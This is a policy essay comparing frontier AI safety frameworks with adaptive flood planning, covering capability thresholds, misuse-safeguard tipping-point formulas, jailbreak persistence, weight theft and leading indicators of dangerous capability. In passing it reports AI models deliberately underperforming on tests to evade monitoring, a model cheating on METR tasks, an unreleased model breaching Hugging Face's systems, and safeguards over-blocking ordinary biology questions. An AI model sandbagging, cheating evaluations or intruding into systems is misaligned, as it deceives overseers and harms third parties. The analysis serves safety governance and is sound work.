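Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April 2026. The framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. The company uses "early warning" tests to detect when a model is approaching a level, and it says it applies safeguards before models reach specific thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025).

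In the 2024 version, as Karnofsky noted, Google DeepMind planned to choose safeguards case by case rather than assign them to particular levels in advance. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise tests. Those tests can show that a warning was false, but they can also delay a pause.

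The 2026 version adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains and a stronger security standard. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes both as improvements. It also finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

### A model reaches Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time. Tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability.

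In this case, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Instead, it announced that it would revise the framework on 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra.

OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It had already slowed down after a separate incident in which, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning,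 a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

Meanwhile, the evidence grew stronger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and, separately, gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

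OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. It had trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, and the model refused 91.5% of such requests in tests, compared with 59% for the previous model. The company had also added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and at first it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI itself judged that these measures reduced the risk enough.

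The framework therefore gave OpenAI a reason to delay, and OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release. But the prepared response was only to stop, so OpenAI had to work out what would allow it to resume. The lower threshold had, in effect, provided some of the lead time for the higher one, because OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February, when it first treated a model as High.

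### Compared with a pathways plan

The table compares DAPP, the version of adaptive pathways used for the IJsselmeer, with the companies' frameworks. The right column mainly describes OpenAI's framework.

| Element | Adaptive pathways | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A measurable standard, such as a water shortage about once in ten years at most | To reduce the risk of severe harm "sufficiently", with no numerical limit |
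| Signpost | Conditions outside the plan, such as sea level or demand for water | Mainly the company's own tests of its models |
| Trigger | A value set far enough ahead of the tipping point to allow for the lead time | A test score that prompts a review, or failure to rule out the capability |
| Prepared action | The next measure, with designs, land or funding arranged early where possible | Safeguards at High; a halt at Critical until the company specifies safeguards |
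| Alternative actions | Several routes, with marked points for changing between them | More safeguards, restricted access or delay, chosen when the case arises |
| Lock-in | Planners identify which choices would close off later ones | No map of which decisions would close off others |
| Review | At fixed intervals, and when signposts change | Tests before relevant releases, and revisions to the framework as the company learns more |

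The vague objective makes the other elements harder to judge. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not state how unlikely such harm must be before a safeguard is good enough. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally omit the required level of assurance, which leaves the framework with little force as a commitment. A Dutch planner can calculate when a measure will fail to meet a standard of one shortage in ten years, but nobody can make that calculation when the standard is "sufficiently".

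Both Anthropic and OpenAI acted when they could no longer rule out a capability. This is more cautious than waiting for proof, and works somewhat like a trigger set ahead of a tipping point. But flood planners decide how far ahead to set the trigger based on how long construction will take. When a company acts because its tests have become too easy, how far ahead it acts depends on how hard the tests happened to be. If two companies had identical models, the one with easier tests would act sooner.

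The frameworks also depend heavily on signposts inside the company. OpenAI consults outside experts and watches for new techniques that could draw more capability out of a model. It promises to review its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are not working, but it does not say how many incidents, or what kind, would require a pause. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted one of the largest pauses of 2026, though the framework had no trigger value for such an event.

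RAND's analysts wanted signposts that are hard to fake, and test scores may not meet that standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. It also reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, flood planners don't have to account for deliberate underperformance when they read a tide gauge. OpenAI's framework lists the problem as an area for further research, and calls for either tests that overcome it or a cautious estimate of what the model could do.

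The frameworks become less specific at the higher levels, where mistakes would do the most harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI's main instruction is to halt in all three of its categories. A pathways planner would want several possible next steps for each category, such as restricting a model to vetted users, removing some of its knowledge or keeping it inside a secure facility, and would estimate the capability level at which each step would stop working. OpenAI did choose among such options for Astra, but only after the warning.

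Lock-in receives little attention, although some decisions about AI are very hard to reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall them. OpenAI's framework treats publication as a significant change that may require a new assessment, but a pathways map would also show which safeguards become impossible afterwards, such as monitoring users, since people can run published weights on their own computers.

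The frameworks resemble adaptive plans most in their provisions for review. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that all twelve explain how they will update them, while eight set conditions for halting development plans. Frequent updates suit a field that changes quickly. They also let a company move a threshold when a model gets close to it, whereas the Environment Agency cannot change the level of the Thames in the same way.

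### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

Until recently these frameworks were entirely voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from the start of 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety section agree to maintain a framework that defines risk tiers.

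OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU shows how much their rules leave to the company. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet the top two of its three tiers for cyberattacks and for biological weapons use almost the same wording as OpenAI's existing High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI describes the tiers for manipulation and most of those for loss of control over a model as exploratory.

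The document commits OpenAI to assess this framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It also uses "trigger points" to mean occasions for a lighter round of testing, such as the release of an updated model. OpenAI says it may run these tests to find out whether it needs more safeguards, but it does not commit to running them or to installing any particular safeguard.

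None of the four sets of rules specifies the capability at which a particular safeguard must be in place. The precise numbers in the laws concern the scale of harm, the size of the company and the time allowed for reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will give them 72 hours, with both periods starting only after something has gone wrong.

A duty to publish and follow a framework can still matter, because a company that quietly ignores its own threshold risks a legal penalty as well as embarrassment. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits, which could check whether a company ran the tests it promised and responded as it said it would. But a company with a high or vague threshold may find it easier to comply than a company with a low and precise one.

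Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since proposed going further. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits, with safeguards required before each step up in capability. Such an agreement would resemble a sequence of measures more than any single threshold does, provided the companies could agree on how to measure a step.

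## At what capability level does a misuse safeguard stop being adequate?

A misuse safeguard has a tipping point, just as a dike does. To find it, a developer decides how much expected harm is tolerable, holds the safeguard constant, and estimates how capable the model could become before expected harm exceeds that limit.

### A formula for the tipping point

Suppose people make *N* attempts a year to use a model for a particular kind of catastrophe, and a fraction *b* of the attempts get past the safeguard. The model's help adds *u* to the chance that each of these succeeds. A success does harm *H*, and the most harm the developer or a regulator will tolerate in an average year is *R*. The safeguard is adequate while

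*N* × *b* × *u* × *H* ≤ *R*

and its tipping point is the value of *u* at which the two sides are equal:

*u*∗ = *R* / (*N* × *b* × *H*)

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and *R*/*H* is 0.01, which means tolerating one such catastrophe a century on average. If 1% of attempts get past the safeguard, the tipping point is 0.01 / (100 × 0.01), or 1 percentage point of added success. If 0.1% get past, it is 10 percentage points. With no safeguard, *b* is 1 and the tipping point is 0.01 percentage points.

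A developer that expects its next model to give attackers ten times as much help must make its safeguard ten times harder to pass or accept more risk.

A developer needs a value for *R* to do this calculation, but OpenAI's framework, for one, sets no numerical limit on risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers model the risk and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. They point out that published risk estimates mostly just measure capability, which is an input to a risk model, not its result. A capability test score helps to estimate *u* but doesn't directly measure the other terms in the formula.

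### What the formula leaves out

Attackers can try more than once. If each try had an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. So *b* depends on how persistent attackers are and how quickly the developer bans them.

Attackers also learn from one another. A "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a safeguard for almost any request, would raise *b* for everyone who heard of it. If a safeguard lets 0.1% of attempts through for eleven months and 50% in the twelfth, the average for the year is about 4.3%, and the tipping point falls from 10 percentage points to about 0.2.

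*N* can also grow, partly because of the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also from SaferAI, divides AI's contribution to cyber risk into effects on efficacy, volume and targets. The first two correspond roughly to *u* and *N*. If a new model doubles both, expected harm quadruples, but a developer who tracks only *u* would expect it to double.

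The largest omission is the chance that someone steals the model's weights, since a thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a theft and *M* the number of malicious attempts that people would then make with the copy. Counting only one year of such use, the tipping point becomes

*u*∗ = *R* / (*H* × (*N* × *b* + *q* × *M*))

If *b* is 0.1% and there is a 1% chance that the weights are stolen and the copy is used in 100 attempts, the tipping point drops from 10 percentage points to 0.9. Perfect classifiers would raise it only to 1, so a developer in this position would gain far more by protecting the weights than by improving its classifiers. If the developer published the weights, the tipping point would be 0.01 percentage points, the same as with no safeguard.

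Finally, *u* depends on what else attackers can use. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, a second model adds little. But if two developers each make this argument about the other, neither counts the harm their models make possible together.

### How much does a model help an attacker?

Researchers estimate *u* with uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

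One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the group with models got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

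Few people finished, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that models multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. From a baseline of 6.6%, that interval ranges from a drop of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 9.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needed to complete only these tasks. A safeguard with a tipping point of 10 percentage points would then probably have been adequate for the models of mid-2025. The trial cannot show whether a safeguard with a tipping point of 1 percentage point would have been adequate, because reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6% would require roughly 10,000 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. A real attacker would face further steps, which lowers *u*, but today's models are much more capable than those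 in the trial.

Trials with experts had different results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist on a plan to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the six teams included an expert in plant disease, but two of the teams without one outperformed all three. The teams spent 16 hours on plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

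All six teams had the model, so the exercise does not measure *u* directly, and six teams is a small sample. In a separate trial, five teams drew up plans for biological catastrophes with the model's help, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons, but did not reach the company's threshold for such weapons. The company said this judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

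A single value of *u* for all attackers can therefore mislead. There may be many novices who gain little and a few experts who gain a great deal and could do more damage. A developer would have to estimate the expected harm from each group and compare the total with *R*.

### How long does a safeguard hold?

Because persistence matters so much, researchers have tried measuring safeguards by how long they take to defeat. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

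The developer first pays a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how many requests each member gets answered and how long that takes. Banning members' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would need to get a new account to their recorded time. A second red team measures how long getting a new account takes.

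The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The developer calculates this risk with the model and without it, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

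In this version, safeguards work by costing attackers time. If an attacker needs *r* answers, can use *Q* a day and spends *E*(*r*) days evading the safeguards, then

*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without them

For example, an attacker who needs 100 answers and can use ten a day would take ten days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 70. These safeguards would stop an attacker who gives up after a month, but they may be useless against a group prepared to work for a year.

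The red team keeps working after the release, because a larger pool of users may find weaknesses that the team missed. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

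The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on invented inputs. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose cautious versions of them. The argument also works only for harms that take weeks of preparation. An attacker who needs only a few answers and a few days may cause harm before the developer responds.

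The argument also has a gap at the start, because the developer has to show that the model creates serious risk through only one route, and the evidence for this is expert opinion. Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases do not try to map every route to harm, so they cannot replace a full risk model. A developer could make a convincing case that its safeguard is adequate for the route it studied and still miss the route an attacker uses.

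### The ladder of safeguards

A model too weak to help with misuse needs no safeguard against it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to help from those based on measures to control misuse. In the example above, the inability argument no longer holds once *u* exceeds 0.01 percentage points. The developer then has to choose among stronger measures, which the table lists roughly from least to most restrictive.

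| Safeguard | What it does | What makes it inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests, which lowers *b* | Users find ways to get answers anyway, or someone with the weights removes the training |
| Classifiers | Separate systems detect and block requests or answers, which lowers *b* further | A general way around them spreads faster than the developer can repair them |
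| Vetted access | Limits a capability to approved users, which lowers *N* | Someone misuses or steals an approved user's access, or the group becomes too large to check |
| Protected weights | Makes theft harder, which lowers *q* | The thief has greater resources than the security was built to resist |
| No release | Removes outside users | Theft, misuse by staff, or harmful actions by the model itself |

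Developers combine these measures. They need to protect the weights at every stage, because anyone who steals them can bypass both the classifiers and the vetting. Keeping a model unreleased does not prevent theft.

Vetting helps only if approved users can protect their own access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an announcement about its programme for vetted organisations, Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These are sensible organisations to help first, but attackers already have reason to break into them.

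Weight security is the weakest part of Anthropic's defences against the most capable attackers. The company wrote in June 2026 that a determined state with enough resources could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this. That judgement concerns *M* and the number of would-be thieves, which could change much faster than a company can rebuild its security.

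Stronger safeguards also block more legitimate work. Anthropic chose broad coverage over precision in Fable 5's safeguards so that it could release the model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update two months after the release cut the number of biology-related requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Many of the diverted requests were ordinary questions, such as how to interpret laboratory results. A safeguard can therefore fail in practice at a capability level where it still prevents enough harm, because users or the company will no longer tolerate it.

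### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that the available safeguards were inadequate for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. The company decided against a general release and offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work.

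Anthropic stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The company's thresholds therefore did not mark the point at which it considered its safeguards no longer adequate. Managers noticed the problem during testing and acted outside the policy.

Anthropic also said that it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try them on a less dangerous model (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). On 9 June, less than three months after it had found no existing safeguard sufficient, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

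Anthropic released the model in two versions with identical weights. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted users. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that, in most of Anthropic's products, pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who fails to get past these classifiers may still get some help from the older model. If this help adds 0.005 percentage points to the chance of success, then with 100 attempts a year and *b* at 0.1%, it would use up half the tolerated harm and lower the tipping point for the stronger model from 10 percentage points to about 5.

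Anthropic tested the new cyber safeguards with an automated attacker that tried to make each model complete a set of offensive tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found no universal jailbreak and completed only two tasks, both among the simpler ones. This result is less reassuring because the competition rules prevented highly automated attacks.

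The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress. Its testers got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within hours, and about two days later they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. By the time of the release, they had not got it to complete long tasks reliably. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to repair them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

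These tests are good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than its predecessors'. They do not show that the safeguards were adequate, because Anthropic gave no figure for tolerable harm and nobody knows how the success rate on test tasks relates to *b*. If *b* were 5%, the tipping point in the earlier example would be only 0.2 percentage points.

The US government soon barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic took both offline within days of their release, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

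Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, criticised the ban. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. In the formula's terms, he thought *u* was close to zero. If so, the ban denied people a useful model and prevented little harm. But his claim concerns Fable with its safeguards working, so it does not establish how much the model would help someone who got past them.

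Other developers have since restricted their strongest models. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, although OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. OpenAI also reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. According to Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that these limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to repair their own systems.

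## What can be observed before a dangerous capability arrives?

Knowing the capability level at which a safeguard stops being adequate helps only if the developer can see that level approaching. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which is too little time to build much that is new. Planners would prefer a leading indicator, a signpost that changes before the dangerous capability is present.

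### What a good indicator needs

A useful indicator changes early enough for someone to respond. The capability seldom arrives without a warning from it, and it rarely raises a false alarm. Developers can measure it often, since a yearly reading helps little when companies release new models every few months. Neither a company nor a model can easily change the reading without changing the capability. Models can underperform without saying so, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026).

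Fewer misses usually mean more false alarms. Suppose developers test 100 models for a skill related to a weapon, and within a year 10 of these models have successors with the dangerous capability. The table gives invented results for two trigger scores.

| Trigger score | Correct warnings | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 25% |
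| 60 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 40% |

Lowering the trigger from 60 to 40 prevents three misses and adds 18 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm. Even then, three out of four alarms would be false, and managers might stop taking them seriously. The share of false alarms rises as dangerous successors become rarer. If only 2 of the 100 models had dangerous successors, about 94% of the alarms at the lower trigger would be false.

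### Tests of component skills

A dangerous task usually has many steps, and a model can improve at the steps long before it can complete all of them. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and has the same independent chance of success at each. If it succeeds at 80% of steps, it completes the task in about 1% of attempts. At 90%, this rises to 12%, and at 99%, to 82%. Tests of single steps would therefore show the improvement much earlier than tests of the whole task, which would show almost no success and then a sudden jump.

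In the mid-2025 biology trial, novices with models did better at most steps but did not finish the core tasks more often, which is consistent with this. But the arithmetic is only a guide, because real attackers can repeat a failed step, and the hardest step may be one that nobody tested.

Karnofsky suggests testing for component skills that a model would need before it could pass a full-scale trial. If a skill really is a prerequisite, testing for it will rarely miss a model that has the dangerous capability, but it will produce more false alarms as models improve.

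Developers need a series of tests of increasing difficulty, and have to keep replacing the easy ones. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, which means the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues recommend private test sets and benchmarks that add new questions every month.

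### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

Some tests remain difficult for AI for much less than two years. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments, and the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the leading AI models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A government that checked the test once a year could have found it nearly saturated just one check after seeing scores near zero.

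Test results also depend on how testers run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If a planner had set a trigger at 90%, Astra would have reached it only with the adapted setup. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for a dangerous capability, but a test for one could fail as a signpost in the same way.

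### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure of general progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It times human experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each model on the same tasks six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In symbols, the curve is

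*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human expert time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon completes 80% of two-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task. The model itself typically works several times faster than a person.

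METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would go from one-week to four-week tasks in about seven months. At the average pace from 2019 to 2025, slightly under two doublings a year, this would have taken over a year.

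Extrapolating the trend has already led one careful forecaster to underestimate progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this prediction already looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for Astra, which is at the top of Cotra's range.

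Individual readings are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, equivalent to about 13 months of progress at the latest doubling rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took humans 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that readings above that length were unreliable. The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

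The longer tasks should help, but METR's report on the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR also needs at least one to two weeks for a measurement, and it skips some models.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to a little over four months of progress at the latest pace. A planner who sets a trigger at a particular task length needs the horizons to be accurate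 as well as the trend.

Doublings of the time horizon also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that they had almost as much difficulty with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

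The larger doubt is whether long benchmark tasks resemble the work that matters. The November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work and none met its standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with AI companies' own figures for internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

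Progress towards a dangerous capability depends a lot on how easily someone can check whether an attempt worked. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can use the results to train models. A working cyberattack is also easy to verify, while testing a recipe for a pathogen may take weeks in a laboratory. The length of tasks that AI can complete is therefore probably a better leading indicator for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

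### Training compute

Planners can estimate the computing power that will go into training a model well in advance, because companies must order chips and build data centres long before the model exists. These estimates can show that stronger models are likely, but not which capability will appear or which safeguard to build.

A rule tied only to the scale of training can also miss rapid progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to argue that such a rule is likely to be incomplete. Developers now get large gains from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

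Anthropic is a recent example. A METR team that spent 11 weeks studying the company's research found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

A planner who watched only compute would have missed any speed-up that came from better methods. Suppose extra compute and better methods had each contributed one unit of progress a year, two in total. If progress doubles to four units while compute still contributes one, better methods must be contributing three. That is triple their earlier contribution, and the compute figures would not show the change.

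### How much AI research AI does

Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. Unlike a test score, it shows that every other signpost may start changing faster. If progress doubles in speed, a signpost that used to give a year's warning gives six months.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. The size of that acceleration is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

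This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold in the middle of the range. A model reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it, though Cotra had not seen the redacted parts of the report.

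Companies can count research activity more easily than they can measure progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these counts because research has many other bottlenecks. A November report from OpenAI with the same main title (2026) also tracks how researchers spend their time, what agents cost relative to staff, and an index of model capability. Performance on single tasks varies widely. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

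A controlled trial can measure the speed-up more directly. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, but testers could repeat it with each new model.

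### Incidents in the field

An incident comes too late to warn of the capability that caused it, but it can warn of a more dangerous one. For example, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems before OpenAI concluded that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. Near misses are even more useful, for the same reason that Dutch flood planners count alarms as well as barrier closures.

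The main weakness of using incidents as a warning sign is that they have to be reported. Xavier cites work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which treats media reports of AI incidents as a possible early warning but an incomplete measure of harm. Coverage varies with what interests the press, so a rise in reports may reflect more attention rather than more incidents, and a year with few reports may mean that incidents went unnoticed. A biological attack might also have no smaller incident before it. Incidents are therefore more useful for revealing dangers that planners overlooked than for showing that a danger is absent.

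### Limit evaluations

The most convincing test comes as close as possible to the dangerous act. Karnofsky's limit evaluations aim to do this, and are the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. A model that passes them might still lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled test differs from the real world, but no further practical test could settle the question.

The closer a test is to the real task, the less warning a pass can give, because a model that passes may already be dangerous. Realistic tests can also be slow. By the time the results of the biology trial appeared in 2026, developers had released much more capable models. If a trial takes a year from planning to publication, the length of task that leading models can complete will double more than three times during that year at the latest rate.

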